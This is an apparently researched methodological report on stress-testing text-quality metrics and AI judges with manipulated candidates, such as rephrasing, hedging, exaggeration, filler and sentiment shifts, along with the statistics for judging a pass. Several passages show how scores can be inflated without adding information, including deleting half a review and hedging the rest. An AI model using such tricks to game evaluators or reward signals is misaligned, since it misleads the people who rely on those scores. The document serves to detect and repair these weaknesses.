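| Rephrasing | This paper presents a model that predicts hospital readmissions from discharge notes and, as the authors report, runs faster than its predecessors. Because the training and test patients come from the same ward, however, its accuracy may not carry over to other settings. I therefore recommend rejection until the authors evaluate it at a second hospital. |
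| Meaningless elongation | The original, followed by: This review has considered the aims, methods and findings of the paper. I hope that these comments are useful. |
| Positive shift | … It is impressively fast, as the authors report. The test patients come from the same ward as the training patients, so a wider test would make these promising accuracy figures more convincing. With a test at a second hospital, I would gladly recommend acceptance. |
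| Negative shift | … Speed is its one advantage over earlier models, and we have only the authors' report for that. The test patients come from the same ward as the training patients, so the accuracy figures are hard to trust elsewhere. I cannot recommend acceptance without a test at a second hospital. |
| Neutral shift | … It may be somewhat faster than earlier models. The test patients come from the same ward as the training patients, which might affect the accuracy figures. A test at a second hospital could be worth considering. |
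| Extreme shift | … It is vastly faster than earlier models. The test patients come from the same ward as the training patients, so the accuracy figures are worthless elsewhere. I recommend outright rejection until the authors test it at a second hospital. |

In **rephrasing**, a language model rewrites the candidate in a given style without changing its meaning. The rewritten example is smoother and has more connecting words, but it gives the editor the same facts and advice. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used two models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, to test whether a metric scored one model's prose higher than the other's. A metric that relies on a language model might give higher scores to text that resembles that model's own.

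**Meaningless elongation** adds the same empty sentences to every candidate. It tests whether a metric rewards length, as Goldberg and colleagues found human evaluators do. The 2026 version is simpler than the 2024 version, in which GPT-4o also picked out two strengths and two weaknesses from each review for the added text to repeat. Because the added sentences are now fixed, a developer can read them once to check that they contain no information about any paper.

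The other four manipulations change how strongly or how favourably the candidate expresses its opinions. A **positive shift** tests whether praise raises the score, which seems a real danger because authors rated reviews much more highly when the reviews recommended accepting their papers. A **negative shift** tests whether harsher criticism raises the score, since a metric might score harsh reviews as if they were more rigorous.

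Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced the last two. A **neutral shift** hedges each claim, so that "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit". Hedging could raise the score if a metric penalises contradictions between the candidate and the reference, because a sentence with almost no content is hard to contradict. An **extreme shift** exaggerates each claim, so that "a reasonable approach" becomes "a groundbreaking contribution". It detects metrics that reward confident wording.

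Not every alteration suits every text. Xu and colleagues applied elongation and rephrasing to all seven of their datasets, but flipped opinions only in the three that contain peer reviews, because most summaries and medical answers have no overall verdict to reverse. In 2024, they tried their earlier tests on restaurant reviews, which have no abstract from which to write a surface report, so they substituted reviews of other restaurants. They also dropped the elongation test because those reviews have no fixed sections to introduce. A developer with a new task will probably need to redesign some of the twelve alterations and may need to invent others for shortcuts that only writers in her field would think of.

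### Checking that an alteration is what it claims to be

A language model writes most of these altered texts, and it does not always follow its instructions. If it adds a useful fact, the score should rise, but the developer will mistake the increase for a flaw in the metric. She should therefore check the texts before trusting the scores.

To check that an altered text adds no information, a tester can start by listing everything used to produce it. Xu and colleagues (2024) rely on a criterion from the statistician David Blackwell, under which one source of information is no better than another if it could be produced from the other alone, even with some randomness. They argue that sentence deletion, and deletion followed by completion, can be regarded as meeting this criterion, since the model that completes the text receives only what is left of the review. Rephrasing also meets it if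 the model receives the review but not the paper, since a model with both could add information from the paper.

A surface report does not meet the criterion, because the helper writes it from the abstract without seeing the review it replaces. In the example above, the helper guesses that "the evaluation may be too narrow", an objection that would fit many papers but happens to be close to the reviewer's best point. The replacement could also contain something relevant that the reviewer left out.

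The problem is worse for question answering, where the helper receives only the question. A language model can answer many medical questions from what it learned in training, so its answer may contain more correct information than the original, which was also machine-generated in the medical dataset. Xu and colleagues (2026) say only that surface reports sometimes omit important information. AI judges gave the helper's medical answers much higher scores, which the paper treats as a failure of the judges, but some of the increase may have been deserved. Someone with medical knowledge would have to compare the answers to check.

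A meaningless string of characters can carry information about the task. Some of the surface changes that Robertson and Koyejo tested inserted tags computed from the context of a response. If that context includes the source document, two responses to the same document will receive matching tags, which are good evidence for a metric that tests whether two texts share a source. The tags are useless to a reader, but they were not computed from the response alone. Adding an identical string to every text, which Robertson and Koyejo also tried, avoids this problem.

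Next, the developer should look for facts that the helper slipped in. One way is to break the new version into single claims and mark any that the old version does not support. A second language model can do a first pass, and a person can then read a random sample. If she reads 60 rewrites and finds no added facts, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one rewrite in 20 contains one. (This assumes that she would notice an added fact when she saw it.)

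Contamination matters more when the effect is small. If one rewrite in ten adds a new, relevant fact that deservedly raises its score by one standard deviation, the average score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. This is about the increase that GPT-4o showed in 2024 after Llama 3.1 had rewritten the reviews, so an effect that small calls for a close reading of the texts. An increase of half a standard deviation would require half the rewrites to contain such a fact, which a quick reading would reveal.

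The opposite mistake is to lose information by accident. The neutral version of the invented review drops "I recommend rejection" and leaves only a suggestion about a second hospital. The hedging has removed the verdict, so this supposed manipulation is also a degradation. A careful neutral shift would keep some form of the verdict, such as "I would lean towards rejection". Positive and negative shifts can go wrong in a similar way. For example, a strong enough positive shift to a harsh review amounts to an opinion flip.

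A metric can pass a manipulation test it should fail if the rewritten text accidentally loses information. Suppose a metric adds 0.3 points for a cautious tone and subtracts 0.3 points for a missing verdict. If a rewrite meant only to make the tone more cautious also drops the verdict, the score stays the same and the metric passes. But a writer could still gain 0.3 points by hedging everything except the verdict. The developer could guard against this by requiring each rewrite to give the same verdict as the original and discarding any that doesn't.

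If the person writing the altered texts cannot tell whether an alteration removes anything relevant, it is fairer to classify it as a manipulation. If she calls it a degradation, she will fail any metric whose score stays the same, even when the score should not have changed.

Degradations can also remove less information than intended. In the examples that Xu and colleagues (2024) give, their deletion procedure leaves a one-sentence section unchanged. If a review makes the same point in its list of weaknesses and its closing summary, deleting one mention loses very little. Deleting the second and fourth sentences of the invented review keeps its most important observation, which deleting the first and third would have removed. Compressing the review to "Reject: tested on one ward" cuts it to a tenth of its length, but an editor who already has the abstract might still get most of what she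 needs from it.

To check for this, the developer could show people both versions and ask them to list what they learned about the paper from each. Lists are safer than ratings here, because padding alone can raise people's ratings for coverage, as it did at NeurIPS.

The developer should also check that the texts were actually altered. When a call to the helper model failed in the 2026 experiments, the software kept the original text. This is a reasonable way to keep a long experiment from crashing, but an unaltered text's score won't change if the metric always gives the same text the same score. If a fifth of the texts are unaltered, the average change shrinks by a fifth. This can make a metric look less sensitive to degradation or more robust to manipulation than it is. The developer can quickly count the pairs in which both versions are identical, and she can then repeat the failed calls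 or leave those pairs out.

Testers should publish the exact instructions they gave the model along with the results. The 2024 study's instructions for rephrasing told the model to keep the review's structure, make the language sound more natural and correct the grammar. The 2026 study also let the model rearrange the material. Both studies call this rephrasing, but on conference reviews GEM passed the first version and failed the second.

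## Testing whether the score moved, and reading a pass

Once the altered texts are ready, a short calculation can test whether they change a metric's average score. Interpreting a result of no clear change is harder, because both robust and erratic metrics can produce one.

### The paired comparison

Xu and colleagues (2024) use the same procedure for degradations and manipulations:

1. Score the candidate against its reference.
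2. Alter the candidate.
3. Score the altered version against the same reference.
4. Subtract the first score from the second.
5. After doing this for every text, test whether the average change differs from zero, and report its size in a form that allows comparison between metrics.

Everything else should stay the same between the two scorings, including the instructions to any language model and any unrelated texts the metric uses for comparison. Otherwise the change in score partly reflects differences in the setup.

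In this invented example, two metrics score eight reviews before and after someone adds filler. The two metrics happen to give the same scores before the change.

| Review | Before (A and B) | Metric A after | Change | Metric B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 5 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 8 | +4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
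| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | +2 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | +1 | 5 | −2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.00 | 1.93 | 0.53 | 1.93 | 2.39 |

The paired t-test uses only the changes. The t statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of texts. For metric A, the standard error is 0.53/√8, or 0.19, and t is 2.65. With eight texts, a t beyond 2.36 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that a t this large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the true average change were zero. Metric A's rise is therefore significant. For metric B, the standard error is 0.85 and t is 0.59, well within the range expected by chance.

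The standardised mean difference, d, is the average change divided by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, √((2.00² + 1.93²)/2) = 1.96. For both metrics d is 0.25, because B's later scores are the same eight numbers as A's in a different order. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.25 is equivalent to moving a text from the middle of the original ranking to about the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent interval for d is 0.25 ± 0.23 for A and 0.25 ± 1.02 for B.

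Some papers divide by the standard deviation of the changes instead. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls this version d_z. It depends on both the size of the rise and its consistency, and is 0.94 for metric A and 0.21 for metric B. Comparing results from two papers requires checking which version each one uses.

The t-test assumes that the texts are independent, which is not always true. The smaller student dataset, Peer Grading-XLSK, has 165 reviews but only about 30 project proposals, so several reviews share a proposal and are scored against one another. If an odd proposal shifts the scores of all its reviews together, the confidence interval will be too narrow. A developer could average the score changes for each proposal and run the test on those averages.

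### What counts as a pass

In Xu and colleagues (2026), a metric passes a degradation test if the average score falls significantly (p < 0.05), and passes a manipulation test if the average score does not rise significantly at the same level. Some captions in the paper's appendix print the inequality the wrong way round. In terms of the interval for d, a metric passes a degradation test if the whole interval is below zero and fails a manipulation test only if the whole interval is above zero.

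By these rules, metric A fails the filler test and metric B passes it, even though filler raised both averages by half a point.

A metric needs evidence to pass a degradation test, but it passes a manipulation test whenever evidence is lacking. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the general mistake of reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that there is one but the data were too few or too variable to detect it.

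### How noise hides a rise

A formula shows how much this matters. Xu and colleagues do not give it, but it follows from the definitions. Suppose the scores have the same standard deviation, σ, before and after the alteration, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of scores. The variance of the changes is then

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r).

The average change is dσ, and its standard error is σ√(2(1 − r))/√n, where n is the number of texts. Dividing the first by the second gives

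t = d√n / √(2(1 − r)).

If a metric scores an altered text almost exactly as it scored the original, r is close to 1 and even a small rise is significant. If its scores change erratically, r is low and the same rise is not significant. In the invented example, r is 0.96 for metric A and 0.26 for metric B.

With 200 texts and d = 0.07, the metric fails if the correlation is 0.9 (t ≈ 2.2) but passes if it is 0.3 (t ≈ 0.8).

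In the 2026 results, GEM failed and TVD-MI, the metric that Robertson and Koyejo proposed, passed with practically the same estimated rise. When Xu and colleagues added filler to the reviews in Peer Grading-WH, the GEM score changed by +0.06 ± 0.05, a failure, and the TVD-MI score changed by +0.05 ± 0.14, a pass. Rephrasing produced a similar pair, but on two different datasets. GEM failed at +0.07 ± 0.05 on conference reviews, and TVD-MI passed at +0.08 ± 0.15 on medical answers.

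We can estimate r, which the paper does not report, from the widths of these intervals. By the formula, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96√(2(1 − r)/n) to either side. Random replacement provides a check, because the new text is unrelated to the old one and r should be near zero. The formula then predicts ±0.20 for 200 texts and ±0.22 for 165, matching the intervals the paper reports for most metrics. Applying the formula to the filler test on about 200 reviews gives an estimated r of roughly 0.93 for GEM and 0.5 for TVD-MI.

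TVD-MI is probably noisy because it relies on yes-or-no answers. A language model judges whether the candidate and the reference describe the same item, then does the same for the candidate and each of four unrelated references. The score is the first answer minus the average of the other four. If the first answer flips, the score moves by half its range.

With an interval this wide, the test was unlikely to detect a small rise. If filler raised TVD-MI's scores by 0.05, a test of this size would detect it about 10% of the time. The rise would have to be about 0.20 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

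Noise also reduces d, because random error adds to the standard deviation in the denominator. Suppose filler raises two metrics by the same number of points, and the metrics differ only in their random error. If the less noisy one has r = 0.9 and d = 0.07, the one with r = 0.3 has a d of only 0.04, and its t falls to about 0.5. The noisier metric looks better on both d and t, although filler raises its score just as much.

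A rise too small to detect can still be exploited in training, where a model may receive many thousands of scores. Random errors then largely cancel out, and the small average rise remains. A student who submits one review may be unable to exploit it, since luck will affect a single score far more than filler.

### Setting a margin in advance

The most direct remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. The developer decides how large a rise would matter, called the margin, and passes the metric only if the data rule out a rise that large. The two-sided version is called equivalence testing and has a long history in drug regulation. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) also describes a version with only an upper margin, which suits tests of manipulated texts because those texts are allowed to lose points.

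The developer checks whether the upper limit of the interval for d is below the margin. Tomek and colleagues explain that the 90 per cent interval corresponds to a test at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent intervals that Xu and colleagues publish are therefore slightly stricter than necessary.

The two kinds of test can be combined in four ways, and the filler test on Peer Grading-WH gives an example of each. Xu and colleagues did not set a margin, so the 0.15 used here is only for illustration. The first row is a new metric of theirs, which checks the candidate against each claim in the reference.

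| Metric | Change in d | Upper limit | Significant rise? | Rise of 0.15 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim metric | +0.05 ± 0.06 | 0.11 | No | Yes |
| GEM | +0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.11 | Yes | Yes |
| TVD-MI | +0.05 ± 0.14 | 0.19 | No | No |
| Judge: GPT-4o mini | +0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.41 | Yes | No |

The original rule passes the first and third metrics, and the margin passes the first two. GEM's rise is probably real but small. The TVD-MI result is better described as inconclusive than as a pass or a failure.

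None of the four would pass with a margin of 0.10, but three would with 0.20. The developer should therefore choose and justify the margin before she sees any scores, as she does when deciding what information is relevant. Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule exists and suggest choosing the smallest effect that would change a decision. For a metric, that effect depends on how the metric is used. A metric for training needs a tighter margin than one for sorting existing texts, because a writer who can repeat a trick may turn a small gain into a large one.

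Lakens points out that the same d corresponds to different changes in raw points when the standard deviation differs. Random error inflates the standard deviation, so a fixed margin of 0.15 in d allows a noisy metric a larger rise in points than a steady one. Lakens recommends setting the margin in raw points if this is a problem. That works for a single metric but does not help compare metrics on different scales.

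One possible solution, which Xu and colleagues do not propose, is to divide the rise by the same metric's fall when half the sentences are deleted. This largely cancels the standard deviation. On Peer Grading-WH, sentence deletion lowered GEM's scores by 0.46 and the claim-by-claim metric's by 0.25. The upper limit on the rise from filler was 0.11 for both. At worst, then, filler offsets about a quarter of the fall under GEM and a little under half of it under the other metric. This comparison favours GEM, although GEM failed the official test and the other metric passed. It is rough because the falls are uncertain too.

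Meeting a strict margin takes more texts when the metric is noisy. Suppose the manipulation has no effect and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of 0.10 with the usual one-sided test. By the same formula, she needs about 125 texts if r is 0.9 and about 870 if r is 0.3.

### Making the scores steadier

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in metrics that query a language model can obscure both the correlation with human ratings and the robustness tests. They suggest repeating the model calls, using more unrelated references, and resampling when a decision is close. For metrics that split a text into claims, they also suggest splitting it several times.

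Averaging k independent calls divides the variance of their random error by k. If a correlation of 0.3 were due only to random error in the calls, the developer would need about 21 calls per text to raise it to 0.9. That is expensive but may be cheaper than collecting more reviews.

Repeating a call helps only if the answers can differ, however. Xu and colleagues asked each question once at temperature 0, a setting at which the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the question would change almost nothing. A developer would have to raise the temperature or vary the wording of the question. Even then, averaging removes only the variation between calls. If filler really helps some reviews and hurts others, only more texts will make the average more precise.

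Adding unrelated references should help TVD-MI less than repeating calls. The extra references stabilize the average that the metric subtracts, but the answer about the matched reference still comes from a single question and counts for as much as all the others together. Using several matched references, where the dataset has them, would stabilize that part of the score too.

A developer can also pool results from several studies, which Lakens notes is usually the only way to get enough data when margins are narrow. Xu and colleagues ran the filler test on seven datasets, and the unweighted average of TVD-MI's results is about 0.00 ± 0.05, assuming the datasets are independent. This is much better evidence of robustness than any one of the seven passes. The same average for rephrasing is −0.06 ± 0.05. But pooling can hide differences between tasks. TVD-MI's estimated change from filler was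 +0.12 on SummEval and −0.16 on SPACE, another summarisation dataset, so a developer who only cares about one kind of summary should not rely on the average.

### Allowing for many tests

The 2026 study ran 30 manipulation tests on each metric. If no manipulation had any effect, tests that wrongly show a rise 5 per cent of the time would produce one or two false alarms per metric. The study's tests seem to be two-sided, because one metric passed with a change of +0.12 ± 0.13, which would have been a significant rise in a one-sided test at 5 per cent. A two-sided test splits its 5 per cent between rises and falls, so the expected number of false rises is 0.75 per metric. If the tests were independent, a perfectly robust metric would still have about an even chance of failing at least one.

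The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 30 tests, p would have to be below about 0.0017. GEM's rise after filler was added on Peer Grading-WH has a p of about 0.02, so it would no longer count as a failure and may well be a false alarm. Its rise of 0.13 ± 0.06 when a model hedged every claim in the conference reviews would still count as a failure.

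This correction makes it harder to find a rise, so under the original rule it makes it easier for a metric to pass. A developer who corrects for many tests without setting a margin could therefore approve more bad metrics. If she sets a margin, she can avoid this by passing a metric only if its rise is significantly below the margin in all 30 tests, each at the uncorrected 5 per cent level. If even one manipulation truly raises the score by the margin or more, the metric has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all of them. A good metric may narrowly fail one test by bad luck, but she can then repeat that test on new texts.

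### Checking manipulations against degradations

Noise helps a metric pass manipulation tests but makes it fail degradation tests, so a developer should check both results on the same dataset. TVD-MI passed the filler test on Peer Grading-WH, but removing every other sentence from those reviews changed its score by only −0.05 ± 0.16. Since it could not detect the loss of half the sentences, its pass is weak evidence that adding a few makes no difference. Across the study, TVD-MI passed every manipulation test but missed 15 of 37 degradations.

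GEM's results in the 2024 study are easier to interpret. Its scores fell by 0.19 to 0.40 after the three degradations and by 0.06 to 0.11 after the three manipulations. Xu and colleagues read the smaller falls as a sign that the manipulations removed less information. The absence of a rise is more convincing because GEM's scores clearly could change in response to edits to those reviews.

Pooling the datasets also shows that TVD-MI responds to missing content. Across the seven datasets in the 2026 study, deleting every other sentence lowered its score by an average of 0.17 ± 0.05, while adding filler left it about the same. On a single dataset of 200 texts, the response to missing content is often too weak to separate from noise.

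## How common metrics and AI judges fare, and what repairs achieve

AI judges fail the manipulation tests far more often than chance would explain. Xu and colleagues (2026) put each of their four judges through 30 such tests. Scores rose significantly in 18 tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 for GPT-4o mini, whereas chance would produce about one such rise per judge. These judges nonetheless agreed with human raters better than any other metric in the study.

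The judges did much better on degradations, failing 4 to 10 of 37 tests. Two thirds of those failures came from the surface report, a test that may be unfair to the judges. Apart from that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave significantly lower scores to every kind of degraded text on every dataset. GPT-4o mini was much less reliable. On two of the three sets of peer reviews, its scores did not fall significantly even when a review of something else replaced the original.

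### Which manipulations raised the judges' scores

Hedging every claim raised the score in all 20 tests across the four judges, and exaggerating every claim did so in 19 of 20. Plain rephrasing raised the score in 22 of 28 tests, while filler did so in only 7 of 28. Shifts in a positive direction raised it in 8 of 12 tests, and shifts in a negative direction in 7 of 12.

The table gives the average changes on Peer Grading-WH, the larger set of student reviews, in standard deviations.

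| Manipulation | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | +0.48 | +0.41 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.30 |
| Rephrasing | +0.47 | +0.68 | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.52 |
| Neutral shift (hedging) | +0.19 | +0.58 | −0.02 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.74 |
| Extreme shift | +0.45 | +0.64 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.52 |
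| Positive shift | −0.29 | +0.19 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.19 | 0.00 | +1.09 |
| Negative shift | −0.55 | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.34 | +0.50 |

Hedging and exaggeration both raise scores even though they are opposites, probably because a language model writes both versions and tidies the prose as it goes. On these reviews, plain rephrasing raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores as effectively as either change of tone. Tone may still matter elsewhere. On the medical answers, hedging significantly raised the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, while rephrasing did not. A developer could separate the two effects by comparing the hedged version with a plain rephrasing instead of with the original.

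Some score increases were much larger on other datasets. GPT-4o mini scored the reviews in Peer Grading-XLSK 1.74 standard deviations higher after a positive shift, enough to move a review from the middle of the ranking to about the 96th percentile. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored conference reviews from ICLR 2026 0.59 standard deviations higher after hedging. Scores from the two most robust judges rose less. Rephrasing the ICLR reviews raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.25 standard deviations and GPT-5 mini's by 0.17, which would move a review from the middle to about the 60th and 57th percentiles, respectively.

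Shifts of this size matter if they can offset much of the score a writer loses by leaving out content. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, deleting every other sentence of the conference reviews lowered the score by 1.40, and polishing would recover less than a fifth of that. With GPT-4o mini on Peer Grading-WH, deletion lowered the score by 0.59, while hedging raised it by 0.74. If the two effects simply add up, a student could delete half of her review, have a model hedge the rest, and score higher than before.

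It is partly reassuring that filler did little to raise scores. On SPACE, whose texts summarise customers' opinions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.52 after filler was added, and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.37. But fixed filler is easier to recognise than the 2024 kind, which repeated each review's own points. The 2026 results do not show how these judges would respond to the 2024 kind.

### How word overlap and embeddings respond

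ROUGE-L and BLEU do no better on Peer Grading-WH, where four of the six manipulations raised both scores. On the other two sets of reviews, the same rewrites usually lowered the scores. Rephrasing lowered ROUGE-L by 1.97 standard deviations on Peer Grading-XLSK and by 0.98 on the conference reviews. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but rewriting probably has two opposing effects. It replaces words that the candidate shared with the reference, which removes matches, and it often adds words, which can create new ones.

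A metric passes the test of strategic alignment if its score falls after rephrasing. The fall is still a flaw, because a reviewer who made the same points in different words would score almost two standard deviations lower. Word-overlap metrics also barely respond to meaning. When a model reversed the verdicts in Peer Grading-WH, ROUGE-L rose by 0.28 and BLEU by 0.63.

BERTScore resisted most manipulations on Peer Grading-WH but often failed to penalise lost information. These are the changes after each degradation of the conference reviews:

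| Degradation | BLEU | BERTScore | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.34 | −0.57 | −3.99 | −3.47 |
| Sentence deletion | −0.67 | +0.12 | −1.40 | −1.11 |
| Deletion and completion | −0.35 | +0.56 | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| Surface report | −1.28 | +0.84 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Ultra-concise compression | −3.78 | +1.33 | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Opinion flip | −0.16 | +0.39 | −0.68 | −0.54 |

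BERTScore went up after five of the six. The largest rise came from compression, which also raised BERTScore by 0.81 on Peer Grading-XLSK. BERTScore pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities, so compression may raise the score because a short summary made up of a review's main terms contains few words that lack a good match. A reviewer paid according to BERTScore would do best to write a few dense lines. This would not work on SPACE, where compression lowered BERTScore by 0.33.

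### Are judges wrong to prefer a surface report?

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the surface reports from very little, such as a paper's abstract, the start of a news story or a bare question. Xu and colleagues expected the score to fall. The judges' actual responses varied enormously between datasets:

| Dataset | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE (summaries of opinions) | −1.81 | −2.51 | −1.28 |
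| Peer Grading-XLSK (student reviews) | −1.57 | −1.65 | −1.52 |
| ICLR 2026 (conference reviews) | +0.18 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.47 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| LFQA-E (long answers) | +0.81 | +0.69 | +0.51 |
| MedAESQA (medical answers) | +1.21 | +1.18 | +1.01 |

In the last two rows, the new text is a recent model's own attempt at the question and may be better than the original. Those rows therefore don't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that judges reward plausible but superficial texts.

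The table supports this view. Scores fell steeply where the missing material was hard to guess, such as what a group of customers thought, and rose where the helper could already have known the answer. News stories lie in between because they usually put the main facts first. Even BLEU rose by 0.68 on SummEval, so the surface summaries shared more words with the trusted references than the original summaries did.

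Polished prose also explains little of the rise on medical answers. Rephrasing those answers did not significantly raise their scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, yet scores for the fresh answers rose by a full standard deviation. Favouritism towards the same company's models does not fully explain the rise either, because GPT-5 mini, which comes from a different company, scored the fresh answers almost as highly as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. None of the study's three metrics based on mutual information showed a significant loss of information in the fresh answers on either question-answering dataset.

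A fluent medical answer can still be wrong in ways that a judge misses. The judges agreed only weakly with human raters on this dataset, so their preference alone proves little.

Doctors could settle the matter by comparing the two answers to each question without knowing which is which. A model should first rewrite both answers in the same style, so that polish does not sway the doctors. For each answer, they would list the correct and relevant claims, the mistakes and the important omissions, then say which answer informs a patient better. With 100 questions, a split of 61 to 39 or wider would be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the doctors preferred the originals, the judges would have failed badly. If they preferred the new answers, the surface report would not be a degradation for this task, and Xu and colleagues should exclude it when scoring the judges.

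A useful second experiment would not need doctors. The same model could answer a question twice, once with relevant medical sources and once without. Both answers would have the same author and style, so a judge that scored the better-informed answer higher would be responding to the information.

The conference reviews are a more convincing failure. There, the helper could not have known whether the experiments in the paper held up, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini scored its reviews about as highly as those of human referees. (Some referees may also have read little beyond the abstract.)

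### Newer judges

None of these four judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and a search in October 2026 found no study that tested newer judges on manipulated candidates. The closest study, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), included the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol but reworded the policy the judges had to apply and left the candidates unchanged.

The results give some reason to expect smaller shifts from newer models. The rise after rephrasing on Peer Grading-WH fell from 0.52 with GPT-4o mini to 0.09 with GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini still failed 19 tests, because even a small rise is enough to fail when the judge is consistent.

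AI judges also err in different directions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the longer answer, Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was missing content because it had been truncated, all five correctly chose the longer one at least 88 per cent of the time. A developer therefore has to test the judge she plans to use, and repeat the test when she changes models.

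### Adjusting for length

Developers have tried to repair judges in several ways, starting with length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that gives a chatbot 805 instructions. An AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each of its answers with one from a fixed baseline model, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's past decisions:

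probability of a win = logistic(M + φ × tanh(L) + I).

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. M is the difference in general quality between the model and the baseline. L is the difference in length between their answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The term I adjusts for some instructions suiting one model better than the other, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. Because tanh(L) never exceeds 1, an extremely long answer gets only a slightly larger correction than a fairly long one.

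After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recompute the average win probability. Suppose M = −0.4, φ = 1, I = 0 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the regression gives logistic(0.36), or a 59 per cent chance of winning. Without the length term it gives logistic(−0.4), or 40 per cent, so the weaker model was favoured only because its answer was longer.

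To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. Win rates are percentages against a baseline of GPT-4 Turbo with no such instruction, which therefore scores exactly 50 against itself.

| Model | Ordinary: detailed / standard / concise | Adjusted: detailed / standard / concise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 / 50.0 / 22.9 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
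| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 / 18.3 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 23.7 / 23.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 18.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 / 15.8 / 9.4 | 33.8 / 30.2 / 21.6 |

The correction nearly removed the effect for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo, but it did less for Claude 2.1, which still gained 5 points by going into detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's adjusted win rate could vary from 23 to 29 per cent depending on the length instruction. Some of these gains may be fair, because a request for detail can produce useful detail as well as filler. A cleaner test would add sentences that contain no information.

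The adjustment also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Writers can also exploit the correction itself. Dubois and colleagues took a GPT-4 model's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length. The altered set had an ordinary win rate of 3.7 per cent, but the first version of the adjustment raised it to 25.9 per cent. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2 per cent. The trick would not have helped here, since the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard got adjusted win rates of 30 per cent or more with full answers. But it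 shows that a repair against padding can weaken the penalty for leaving things out, so developers should repeat the degradation tests after any repair.

Even a perfect length adjustment would not stop rephrasing, hedging and exaggeration from raising scores, because all three can work without changing a text's length. These manipulations also fooled the 2026 judges most often, while filler was among the least effective.

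### Adjusting for other features of style

The same regression can include more features. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four to the model that turns people's votes on Chatbot Arena into a ranking: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

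Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The new ranking is not necessarily correct. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For example, an answer that explains each step of a calculation is longer and may also be more accurate. The regression cannot separate how much of the answer's success comes from length and how much from accuracy. If it attributes too much to length, the answer loses some credit it deserves. LMSYS proposed randomised trials as a remedy, and the padding experiment at NeurIPS was a trial of this kind.

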